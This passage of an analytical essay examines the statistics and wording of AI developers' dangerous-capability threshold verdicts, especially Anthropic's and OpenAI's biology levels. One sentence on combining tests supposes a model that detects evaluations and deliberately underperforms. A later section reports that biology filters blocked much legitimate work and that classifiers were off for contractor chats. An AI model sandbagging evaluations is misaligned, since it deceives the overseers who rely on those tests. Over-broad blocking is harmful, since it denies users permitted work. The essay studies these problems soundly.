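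Claude Opus 4.5's result in the expert trial was 1.97-fold, just under Anthropic's twofold threshold. With a 95% guard band, that result would have passed only if its standard error was below about 0.02, which is very hard to achieve in a trial with a modest number of people. Anthropic also weighed other evidence, so the trial may not have decided the verdict, but the published result alone could not show that the model was below the threshold.

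The right width for the band depends on how much harm each mistake does. If a wrong "no" does *k* times as much harm as a wrong "yes", then "no" is the better choice only when the chance of a crossing is below 1 / (1 + *k*). A 5% limit corresponds to a *k* of 19. A developer that says "not crossed" at a 16% chance is acting as if a missed crossing were at most about five times as bad as unnecessary safeguards. That ratio looks far too low for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. But a wrong "yes" can lock biologists out of a useful tool, and a wrong "no" does less damage if the developer keeps some safeguards on anyway. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision rather than a statistical one.

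In commercial testing, ILAC sensibly expects the customer to specify or agree to the decision rule, because the customer bears the risk of relying on the lab's verdict. With biological thresholds, the public bears most of the risk of a wrong "no", but the developer normally chooses the rule alone.

Some rules put the band on the other side of the limit. OIML gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only if the reading is at least about 107 km/h. A developer that announces a crossing only when it has definitive evidence uses the same kind of rule. To be 95% confident on the 100-task test, it would say "crossed" only above about 58%. A score of 55% would be "not crossed" under this rule and "crossed" under the other two.

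The same measurement can pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wide one, so readers can't interpret "passes" without knowing the rule. ILAC therefore wants laboratories to agree on the rule before they measure anything and to state it in the report. For an AI verdict, one added sentence would be enough to state the rule: "We say 'not crossed' only if the chance of a crossing, allowing for sampling error, is below 5%."

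A test's error rate can differ between passes and fails, and it depends on what is being tested. In an OIML example, a factory makes resistors of which 90% meet the specification, and inspects them with a small guard band. Out of 100 resistors, 84 pass, and about one of those is faulty. The other 16 fail, but 7 of them are fine. A "pass" is right 99% of the time and a "fail" only 56%, and both figures would change if the factory made worse resistors. The factory can check these percentages later by measuring a sample with a much better instrument. AI developers have only a few models to count, and no better test to show which of them could really have helped someone make a weapon.

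### Doubt about the proxy itself

All these calculations concern sampling error, the chance variation that comes from which tasks or people the testers used. The larger doubt is usually whether the test reflects the real ability at all. OIML assumes that the item has a single measurable property with an essentially unique true value, and that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant known bias. A voltmeter meets those conditions reasonably well, but a model's ability to help a novice make a weapon does not, because it depends on the novice, the task and the equipment, and nobody knows how to convert a proxy score into a measure of that ability.

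Two results that CSIS cites illustrate the possible gap between written and practical tests. In one study, non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol compared with people who had only the internet. (If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have.) But when 153 people did practical laboratory work, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task. A tester might well say "yes" with only the first result but would lean towards "no" with only the second.

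The models may have helped even though the laboratory trial detected no effect. If the trial split its participants evenly and 10% of each group succeeded, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 percentage points, so the trial would usually miss a true 5-point improvement. The two studies also measured different things. Still, finding a large effect on written work but no detectable effect in the laboratory is a good reason to distrust any verdict based on written work alone.

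As a rough calculation, suppose experts think the 100-task score could overstate or understate the real ability, with a standard deviation of 15 points. This figure is invented because nobody has measured it. Independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, so the total for the 45% score is √(5² + 15²), or about 16 points. The chance that the real ability is above the threshold rises from 16% to 38%. For the 20% score, it rises from practically nothing to about 3%. A guard band covering both kinds of error would be 26 points wide, so a model would have to score below about 24% to pass.

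More testing of the same kind barely helps. If the developer expanded the test to 10,000 tasks, sampling error would fall to half a percentage point, but the chance that a model scoring 45% has crossed the threshold would only go from 38% to 37%. The developer would do better to use the money to find out how the proxy relates to practical work, for instance by running a laboratory trial alongside the written test and comparing the results.

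A 95% confidence interval calculated from the tasks alone therefore covers only sampling error, which matters less than how well the tasks stand in for the capability itself. A developer should treat these two sources of doubt separately, calculating a figure for sampling error and giving its view of the proxy as a judgement. If that judgement is too uncertain for a number, the developer can at least say whether the proxy probably overstates or understates the model's capability.

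### Combining several tests

Developers rarely rely on one test, and how they combine several can matter more than the quality of each. Suppose a developer has six independent tests of the same ability. Each test flags 80% of models that have crossed the threshold and 10% of those that have not. The verdict is "crossed" if enough tests flag the model.

| Alarms needed for "crossed" | False alarms | True crossings caught |
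|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 2 of 6 | 11% | 99.8% |
| 3 of 6 | 1.6% | 98% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 5 of 6 | under 0.01% | 66% |
| 6 of 6 | 0.0001% | 26% |

If one alarm is enough, the developer wrongly says "crossed" for nearly half of the models below the threshold, because the chance that none of the six tests raises an alarm is only 0.9⁶, or 53%. If all six must raise an alarm, the developer misses about three quarters of the real crossings, because the chance that all six do is only 0.8⁶, or 26%. Both rules can sound reasonable in a system card, the first as "no test gave cause for concern" and the second as "the evidence did not consistently show the capability". Requiring three alarms is far better than either, at least on these figures.

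These figures hold only if the tests are independent, but real tests share a model, a testing team and often a style of question. If the six tests always agreed, they would be no better than one test, with 10% false alarms and 80% detection under every rule in the table. Poor elicitation is especially damaging because it lowers all the scores together. If there is a 20% chance that no test raises an alarm, either because testers elicit so badly or because the model detects the tests and underperforms, no counting rule can catch more than 80% of crossings. A seventh test by the same team wouldn't change that, though testing by a different team with different methods might.

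A six-out-of-six rule makes sense when the tests cover different steps and a person needs the model's help with every step. But each test then has to be very sensitive, as the earlier six-step example showed. Before choosing a rule, the developer needs to decide whether its tests all measure the same ability or measure separate ones.

When tests measure the same ability on the same scale, combining the scores is better than counting alarms. Suppose the model completes 45% of the tasks on each of six independent 100-task tests. With the 95% guard band, it passes none of them. If the developer pools all 600 tasks, the standard error falls to 2 points, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is below 1%, and the model passes. The developer loses this information if it turns each score into a yes or a no before combining them. Pooling does not similarly reduce doubt about whether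 the tests are a good proxy for the real capability, because all six may share the same flaw.

### Adding expert judgement

Experts can consider things that scores leave out, such as whether a novice would notice a model's mistakes. Their judgement can also decide the verdict without anyone intending it to. For the model with a 16% chance of having crossed the threshold, suppose a panel of biologists would express concern about 80% of models that had crossed and 20% of those that had not. If the panel is concerned, the chance rises to 43%. If it is not, the chance falls to just under 5%, and a developer with a 5% limit can now say "not crossed".

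This calculation works only if the panel adds new information. Experts who have seen the score will probably be influenced by it, and the developer would then be counting the score twice. It is better for the experts to examine the model's work and write down their probabilities before they see the test results or hear each other's views. The developer can then show them the scores and let them revise their estimates, as long as it keeps both sets of estimates.

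A harder problem is that nobody knows a panel's real hit rate. The 80% and 20% are invented, and experts on biological weapons almost never find out whether such a judgement was right. Since a favourable panel can move a borderline model below the limit, a cautious developer could decide in advance that experts may change a "no" to a "yes" but not the reverse. More models would then be wrongly judged to have crossed the threshold, but the rule would protect against the temptation to keep consulting experts until one is reassuring.

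### What cutting the scale in two costs

Suppose researchers later want to use published verdicts as data, for example to see whether models that crossed a threshold really gave novices more help in the laboratory. They would do much worse with verdicts than with scores. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, worked out the loss for two quantities that follow a joint normal distribution, when an analyst replaces one of them with a label of "high" or "low". The label keeps this share of the variance that the original scores explained:

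share kept = *h*² / (*p* × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the proportion of cases below the cut and *h* is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. At the median, *p* is one half and *h*² is 1/(2π), so the share is 2/π, or about 64%. The abstract gives 0.647, but the derivation gives 0.637. If the scores explained 16% of the variation in laboratory help, the labels would explain about 10%. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) compares the loss of statistical power to throwing away a third of the data.

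The 64% is close to a best case, because the loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle. Cohen found that the label keeps 58% of the explained variance when the cut is half a standard deviation from the mean, 44% at one standard deviation and 27% at one and a half. Capability thresholds are seldom near the median of the models people want to compare. The label "High" explains very little of the difference among new frontier models if nearly all of them are High, and none of it if they all are.

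Cohen's 64% figure describes a relationship across many cases, so it doesn't tell a reader how much of the information in one model's score is kept by a verdict of "not crossed". The figure also depends on the normal distribution, though Cohen thought only extreme departures from it would change the conclusion much. In one such exception, the outcome jumps at the cut, and a yes-or-no label could lose very little. But a capability threshold marks the point at which a company changes its safeguards, and the danger doesn't necessarily jump there.

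Altman and Royston also point out that a cut makes nearly identical cases on either side of it look very different. This applies to individual verdicts too, since scores of 49% and 51% get opposite verdicts under simple acceptance. They also warn against trying several cuts and keeping the one that gives the most convincing result, which exaggerates the difference between the groups. A developer that sets its threshold after seeing the scores could similarly choose one that gives the verdict it prefers.

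A few more categories recover much of the information lost in a yes-or-no verdict. Altman and Royston say the loss can be quite small with four or five groups, and ILAC already describes a four-way statement for laboratories. With a guard band of two standard errors, or 10 points, on each side of the 50% threshold, a score below 40% is a "pass", 40% to 50% a "conditional pass", 50% to 60% a "conditional fail", and above 60% a "fail". The model that scored 20% passes and the one that scored 45% passes conditionally, so readers can tell them apart.

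### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

European rules already call for something like a guard band but don't specify its width. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to sort models into measurable risk tiers based mainly on capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Developers must then apply a "safety margin" when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This margin is a gap the developer requires, not the measured distance to a threshold, which is also called a margin.

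The margin has to allow for more than sampling error. The Code mentions improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's best performance, and people getting around safeguards. It also mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments, which few developers seem to discuss. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue for margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

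But the Code only requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". On the 100-task test, one developer could defend a margin of 8 points because it covers sampling error, another could defend 26 because it also covers doubt about the proxy, and a third might try to defend 2. The margin also applies to the decision that the risk is acceptable, not specifically to the statement that a model is below a tier. So a developer could apparently use simple acceptance for its public verdict and allow for the uncertainty by adding safeguards. That may be safe, but the public verdict of "not crossed" would then have no guard band.

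The Code does require developers to send the EU's AI Office a report before putting a model on the market, detailing their margins and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. So the regulator may know how close a model came to the threshold even when the public sees only the verdict. Developers can choose other ways to comply with the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

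To set a defensible margin, a developer could start with its own record. Suppose it retested its last three models six months after release, with better tools and prompts, and their scores had risen by 4, 7 and 10 points. It could allow 10 points for later improvement and 8 for sampling error, and say "not crossed" only for scores below about 32%. Three models are a small sample, and this margin doesn't account for the doubt about the proxy. But outsiders could check the arithmetic and argue for a different allowance, which they can't do if the developer says only that its margin is appropriate.

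## What to say when the evidence does not settle the question

With a guard band, some models score too high to pass but too low to show that they have crossed the threshold. Evidence in biology is often like this, so testers repeatedly conclude "we cannot rule it out", even though the scheme allows only a yes or a no.

The verdict is yes or no because it determines whether a company puts the stronger safeguards in place before release. The company can't wait for better evidence without also delaying the model. If it applies the safeguards because it can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, it has made a precautionary classification. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this for biology since 2025.

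### What each phrase asserts

Companies word these verdicts in several ways, and the phrases make different claims. They are easy to mistake for synonyms because they often lead to the same safeguards.

| Phrase | What it claims | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| "Meets the threshold" | The model has the ability | Good evidence that the model lacks it |
| "Cannot rule out" | The testers' evidence is compatible with the ability | Evidence the testers already had that excludes it |
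| "Is treated as meeting" | The company applies the safeguards for that level | The company leaving those safeguards off |
| "Does not meet" | The model lacks the ability | A demonstration of the ability |

Saying that a model "is treated as meeting" a threshold mainly describes how the company handles the model. It would be equally true of a model with a 10% chance of having the ability and one with a 90% chance, if the company applied the safeguards to both.

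Some issuers write "does not meet" when they have good evidence that a model is below the threshold, and others when they merely lack good evidence that it is above. The second claim is much weaker, but a reader can't tell from the phrase which one the issuer means.

### Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards meant to withstand sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Its earlier models had all been at ASL-2, which involved training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting the weights from opportunistic thieves. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the higher level. Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger safeguards unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

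In the planning trial where Anthropic had set a fivefold mark, people using Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic considered that too close to the mark. It also cited steady improvement in the models' knowledge of weapons-related science, and concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out the risk as it had for every previous model. It did rule out the risk for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, so the label still distinguished between two current models.

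Anthropic called its decision to apply the safeguards to Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional". They included classifiers that checked exchanges in real time and blocked a narrow set of weapons-related ones, and tighter security around the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing the safeguards when its latest model was Sonnet 3.7, which did not yet need them. This made it much easier to be cautious about Opus 4, which Anthropic would otherwise have had to hold back while engineers built the safeguards.

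One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The question is fair, because Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if they had surpassed one and the required safeguards were in place. On a literal reading of the policy, Opus 4 met neither condition, since Anthropic had not established that the model was sufficiently far from the thresholds or that it had surpassed one. In practice, the company used the second condition.

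When Anthropic answered "yes" at one level as a precaution, it also had to justify a "no" at the next, through a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger safeguards. Justifying that "no" was easy for Opus 4 but not for Mythos 5 a year later.

OpenAI reached a similar position that summer. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company set out in June 2025 how it would strengthen safeguards and expand testing as its models approached the High level in biology. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and said it would "treat this launch as High capability". On 7 August it did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5. The evidence came from proxy tests, such as questions about laboratory protocols and virology troubleshooting, and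 in both cases OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

For both releases, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitored conversations in two stages. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checked them for dangerous content. OpenAI could also ban accounts.

OpenAI stressed that it had not proved that its model crossed the threshold, and Anthropic stressed that it had not ruled out a crossing. Either company could have made both statements. If "definitive" means at least 95% confidence and "rule out" means a chance below 5%, both statements hold when the chance of a crossing is anywhere between 5% and 95%. OpenAI's emphasis on the missing proof is very weak evidence that it thought a crossing was less likely than Anthropic did.

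### Claude Mythos 5 and its successors

The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 gives a verdict on each of Anthropic's two levels and resolves doubt differently for each.

Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Claude Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold for CB-1, the lower level. The model scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 56% on SecureBio's virology test, far above the expert baseline, but on a third automated test it fell short of even the lower of two levels of concern. Anthropic gave more weight to its exercises with human experts and to the record of earlier models, and said it would class the model as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. It decided to "treat Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities" and applied its usual CB-1 safeguards, including a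 bug bounty and rapid responses to newly found ways around them.

For CB-2, the best evidence of a crossing was the generalists' success in the plant biology exercise. Expert graders estimated that the work the teams did in 16 hours would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic took the result as a sign that the model could make up for missing specialist knowledge on at least some tasks. But there were only six teams, and if all six had been equally good, generalist teams would still have taken the top two places one time in five. The exercise is some evidence that generalists with the model can match specialists, but it can't establish that they do.

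On the other side, besides the weak ideation, Anthropic cited poor strategic judgement. The model sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with the plan anyway. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic also discounted impressive test scores because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-specified tasks, and because getting the best science out of a model still takes a lot of expertise.

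Anthropic could not test whether the model's biological designs would work, and it also listed this among the limitations that counted against a crossing. The lack of testing is a gap in the evidence, and the designs might have been better or worse than they looked. Under the CB-1 default, such a gap would have counted towards "yes".

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It considered the model close to the threshold and thought it might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It therefore had the new biology filters on Fable 5 send requests for frontier research to an older model, and began setting up access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities for vetted researchers. It rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any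 earlier model.

The Mythos 5.1 card followed on 1 September. Anthropic ran the plant exercise again, this time with five teams. The specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists'. Biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it the top score, which was reserved for help comparable to a world-leading expert's. The experts had used an early version without the usual refusals. Anthropic suspected that this version showed the weaknesses more strongly than the final model, and acknowledged that this modestly reduced its confidence. It again concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, and it kept the expanded safeguards.

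In the same card, Anthropic describes the CB-1 verdict in several ways. In the summary, it judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the main text, it calls this difficult to establish and explains that it had "conservatively treated" earlier, weaker models as having them. In the discussion of the automated tests, it concludes only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. The safeguards are the same under every wording, but a journalist or official who reads only the summary would mistake a precautionary judgment for an established finding.

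Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, also did not reach CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed and quoted the main evidence. In a new exercise, teams using the model wrote research reports that graders estimated would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In each of two scenarios, most of the 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of a small variation on existing work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement of safeguards as before.

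Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not explained what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He thought the latest improvement probably hadn't taken the model across it, but he wasn't convinced that the method would detect a model that did cross. The published figures, 72.5 days for Mythos 5 and 15 days for Mythos 5.2, come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show whether the margin shrank between June and November. Three verdicts of "does not cross" in five months could mean that the model's capabilities have barely changed or that it is now just short of the threshold.

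### A case from cybersecurity that OpenAI resolved

Doubt of this kind can sometimes be settled quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model and a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company had concluded this only the night before, from preliminary tests and expert assessments. It tightened security around the model, monitored every use of it as an agent, and paused internal work on it that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

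OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) changed the verdict to "meets". Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Then, in exercises led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, each time by combining flaws it had found. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and its release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers.

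Readers learned from OpenAI's wording in August that the company was acting on a suspicion, and from its new wording 25 days later, in September, that it had confirmed the suspicion. The confirmation still involved some judgement, because the Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI described successes against only a few.

In cybersecurity, a working exploit is direct proof of the ability, and testers can produce one on an isolated computer without hurting anyone. Biology has no equivalent. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the threshold was also better defined in cybersecurity, where experts had tracked models through recognised milestones for years, and that biological capability is harder to observe and measure. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it needed more detailed study to assess Opus 4 conclusively. It still found CB-1 difficult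 to judge sixteen months later, after several stronger models.

### One hundred models under two rules

How much a reader should infer from a verdict of "crossed" depends on how much evidence the issuer requires before giving it. In a hypothetical example, developers test 100 models, 20 of which are above the threshold. Under a cautious rule, they flag a model unless the evidence shows it is below the threshold, while under a strict rule they flag it only if strong evidence shows it is above.

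| | Cautious rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among the 20 models above the threshold | 19 | 12 |
| Flags among the 80 models below it | 40 | 4 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 32% (19 of 59) | 75% (12 of 16) |
| Chance that a "no" is wrong | 2% (1 of 41) | 10% (8 of 84) |

Under the cautious rule, about two in three flagged models are below the threshold, so someone who reads "crossed" as a finding would usually be wrong. A "no" under this rule is very reliable. Under the strict rule, a flag is fairly good evidence that a model has the dangerous ability, but one in ten models that get a "no" also has it.

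The cautious rule makes 41 mistakes, of which 40 are wrong "yes" verdicts, while the strict rule makes 12, of which 8 are wrong "no" verdicts. With *k* again as the harm of a wrong "no" relative to a wrong "yes", the total harm is 40 + *k* under the cautious rule and 4 + 8*k* under the strict one. The cautious rule therefore does less harm whenever *k* is above 36/7, or about 5, even though it makes more mistakes. A realistic *k* for biological weapons is much higher, so on these figures the case for acting cautiously is strong.

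An issuer can also use both rules at once. Suppose the cautious rule flags every model that the strict rule flags. The issuer then says "meets" if both rules flag a model, "cannot rule out" if only the cautious rule does, and "does not meet" if neither does.

| Verdict | Models | Truly above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "Meets" | 16 | 12 (75%) |
| "Cannot rule out" | 43 | 7 (16%) |
| "Does not meet" | 41 | 1 (2%) |

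The issuer can apply the same safeguards to the top two groups and protect against 19 of the 20 dangerous models, as before. But readers can now distinguish a 75% chance that a model is dangerous from a 16% chance. If a summary or news report changes "cannot rule out" to "crossed", readers lose that distinction and all 59 models appear to have a 32% chance.

These percentages also depend on how many models are truly above the threshold, which nobody knows. If the rules keep the same detection and false-alarm rates but only 5 of the 100 models are above, a flag from the cautious rule is right just 9% of the time. If 60 are above, that flag is right 74% of the time, but a "no" is wrong 13% of the time under the cautious rule and 39% under the strict one. So as models improve, a "yes" from an unchanged rule becomes more trustworthy and a "no" less so. This is a reason to be more wary of the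 third "not CB-2" in a row than of the first, unless the tests have improved too.

To interpret a verdict, a reader needs to know what the issuer concludes by default when the evidence is inconclusive, how often its tests miss real crossings and raise false alarms, and how common crossings are among similar models. The issuer can state its default in a sentence, but nobody has measured the error rates in biology, so a reader has to estimate them roughly. Knowing the default is still very useful on its own. Anthropic's CB-1 verdicts come from something like the cautious rule, which treats a model as over the threshold when the evidence is inconclusive, so "treated as CB-1" is weaker evidence of capability than it sounds. Its CB-2 verdicts come from something closer to the strict rule, which treats such a model as under the threshold, so "not CB-2" is weaker reassurance than it sounds.

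### Whether caution empties the label

The obvious objection to precautionary classification is that the label becomes uninformative. If every new frontier model receives it, and the company admits each time that it isn't sure the model has crossed the threshold, readers learn about the company's caution but very little about the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes a "zone of ambiguity", in which models had clearly approached a threshold but the company remained substantially uncertain whether they had passed it. Anthropic applied the safeguards in these cases, but found that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case" when it wanted the rest of the industry to act too. Its precautions don't bind competitors, who can look at the same evidence, point out that nobody has shown that a model crossed the threshold, and release similar models with fewer safeguards.

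Anthropic's case is weak partly because of its wording. Officials can easily ignore "we cannot rule it out", since that is true of almost any danger. A 16% chance that a model could help novices make a mass-casualty weapon would be a strong reason for the whole industry to act. Anthropic could have made a stronger case by giving even a rough probability from its experts. That estimate would have been hard to defend in detail, but a yes-or-no verdict based on the same judgement is also hard to defend.

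Caution can also reduce the incentive to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic says that when the necessary safeguards are in place, it may go into less detail on this question because it is "less load-bearing" for the overall risk assessment. That is a sensible way to spend a limited testing budget if only the safeguards matter, but regulators, researchers and other developers also use the verdict, and the safeguards could fail. Anthropic thought that a highly capable state attacker could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It would then matter a great deal whether the model had really crossed the threshold.

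Precaution also hinders legitimate users. Fable 5 launched with filters that Anthropic had designed for wide coverage first and precision later. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. For two months, the filters had stopped a lot of work that Anthropic never meant to stop. But the company could correct that mistake within weeks, which it could not have done if it had released a dangerous model without filters and discovered the danger too late.

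A precautionary label is only as good as the safeguards behind it. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Contractors presumably pose less risk than anonymous members of the public, and a missing filter doesn't mean that anyone asked for anything dangerous. But if a verdict mainly asserts that the company applies certain safeguards, a gap in those safeguards undermines its main claim. To judge how much reassurance "treated as" offers, readers need to know where the safeguards apply, including whether they cover staff, contractors and partners.

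*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making the grey area more informative by keeping thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding levels between them. Each level would be based on something testers can measure, such as how long a task takes with the model or how much a person has to correct its work. A company would commit in advance to the results that trigger each level, and would have to justify not escalating once it saw them. This would have suited Mythos 5, because Anthropic had measured large time savings and added safeguards at its own discretion. But the post leaves the choice of levels to people with more expertise, and each new level would have its own borderline cases. A company that can't say whether a model meets CB-2 might also struggle to say which corrections by an expert count as serious.

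The objection doesn't seem to justify withholding safeguards until someone proves that a model has crossed the threshold. If *k* is anywhere near realistic, waiting for proof is the worse policy, and in biology the proof may never come. But the objection is a good reason to use "meets" only for models that the evidence shows to be above the threshold, and "treated as meeting" for the rest, in both the summary and the main text.

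A company that gives a provisional verdict should also explain how it will resolve it. For Opus 4, Anthropic could have named the study that would settle the question, the results that would move the verdict in either direction, and a date by which it would report back even if the study was inconclusive. Even if the model is obsolete by then, the result would help show whether the company's cautious "yes" verdicts tend to be right.

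## Working out how much a verdict reveals

A bare verdict gives away less than the test results behind it. To work out how much less, it helps to measure both in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a reader gave an answer a probability of *p* beforehand, learning that it is true carries

information = log₂(1 / *p*) bits

An answer the reader thought had a one-in-two chance carries one bit of information, an answer with a one-in-four chance carries two, and an answer the reader was certain of carries none.

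Suppose outsiders give a new model a 10% chance of having crossed a capability threshold. A "yes" would give them log₂(10), or 3.3 bits, of information, while a "no", which they already expected, would give them only log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. Before the announcement, the expected information is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.1 × 3.3 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.47 bits.

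| Chance outsiders gave to a crossing | Bits in a "yes" | Bits in a "no" | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 4.3 | 0.29 |

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of expected information, and it carries that much only when outsiders think the two answers are equally likely. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries log₂(101), or about 6.7 bits, if all 101 values are equally likely. This is about 14 times as much as the verdict in the 10% row.

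The bottom row is probably closest to OpenAI's High level today. In July 2026 OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, including Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. Anyone who had followed the company's verdicts since 2025 would have expected this and learned very little from it.

The one-bit limit assumes that outsiders' odds match how often crossings really happen. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (Macdonald and Kemp, 2018) covers the case where they don't. It splits the amount an inspector is expected to learn about a warhead into two parts. "Natural learning" is what someone with accurate prior beliefs would gain, and the warhead's owner can calculate it without knowing anything about the inspector. "Corrective learning" is the extra gain from correcting mistaken beliefs, and it has no general upper limit. If half of such models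 have crossed the threshold but outsiders believe that only 10% have, an accurate verdict carries 1 bit of natural learning and 0.74 bits of corrective learning. A developer that has kept quiet about fast progress therefore reveals more with its first verdict than one whose readers already knew roughly how capable its models were.

When verdicts are sometimes wrong, readers learn more about which verdict the developer gave than about the model. In the earlier example of 100 models, 20 were above the threshold and the cautious rule flagged 59. A reader who knows those rates and then sees a verdict gains an average of 0.98 bits about which verdict the developer gave, but only 0.12 bits about whether the model is above the threshold. The strict rule's verdicts provide 0.21 bits about the model, and the scheme with "cannot rule out" as a third answer provides 0.25. A precautionary yes-or-no verdict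 therefore reveals very little about the model's ability, whether the reader is well-meaning or malicious.

### How verdicts add up

Suppose a developer has seven nested thresholds, each harder to reach than the one before, and publishes a verdict on each. A model that has reached the fifth level has also reached the first four, so the verdicts can only place it in one of eight bands, from "none" to "all seven". If the bands are equally likely, the seven verdicts carry log₂(8), or 3 bits. Seven unrelated verdicts would have 128 possible combinations and could carry seven bits. OpenAI and Anthropic each have two levels in biology, which makes three bands and at most 1.6 bits.

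Someone who could choose the thresholds would learn faster. They could ask about the fourth level, then about the middle of whichever half remained, and find the right band in three questions. Seven such questions are enough to recover any whole-number score from 0 to 100, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁷, or 128, possibilities, and there are only 101 scores. A developer willing to answer any yes-or-no question about a score would therefore soon reveal it.

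The information from verdicts on successive models also adds up. If each new release has a 10% chance of being the first to cross, each "no" carries 0.15 bits and a "yes" carries 3.3, so five "no" verdicts followed by a "yes" carry 4.1 bits. They also date the crossing to the interval between the fifth and sixth releases. Outsiders can sometimes estimate how far a model is past the threshold, too. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50%, and outsiders know that scores rise by about 4 points per release. The first model to cross must have scored between 50% and 54%, and the model three releases later probably scored between 62% and 66%.

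Real verdicts show less precisely when a model gained an ability. The precautionary label in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* shows when the company decided to apply the High safeguards, but the models could have gained the ability earlier or later.

### Red and green lights in warhead inspection

Arms-control researchers have tried for decades to design an inspection that reveals only a yes-or-no answer. A state that wants to prove it is dismantling a nuclear warhead has to convince foreign inspectors that the warhead is genuine without showing them its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has yet attempted this under an agreement with another. Past treaties between Washington and Moscow focused on missiles and bombers rather than warheads.

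One solution is an information barrier, an instrument that takes a detailed radiation measurement but shows only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that the host country has to check that the instrument doesn't leak secrets, and the inspectors have to check that the light reflects a genuine measurement.

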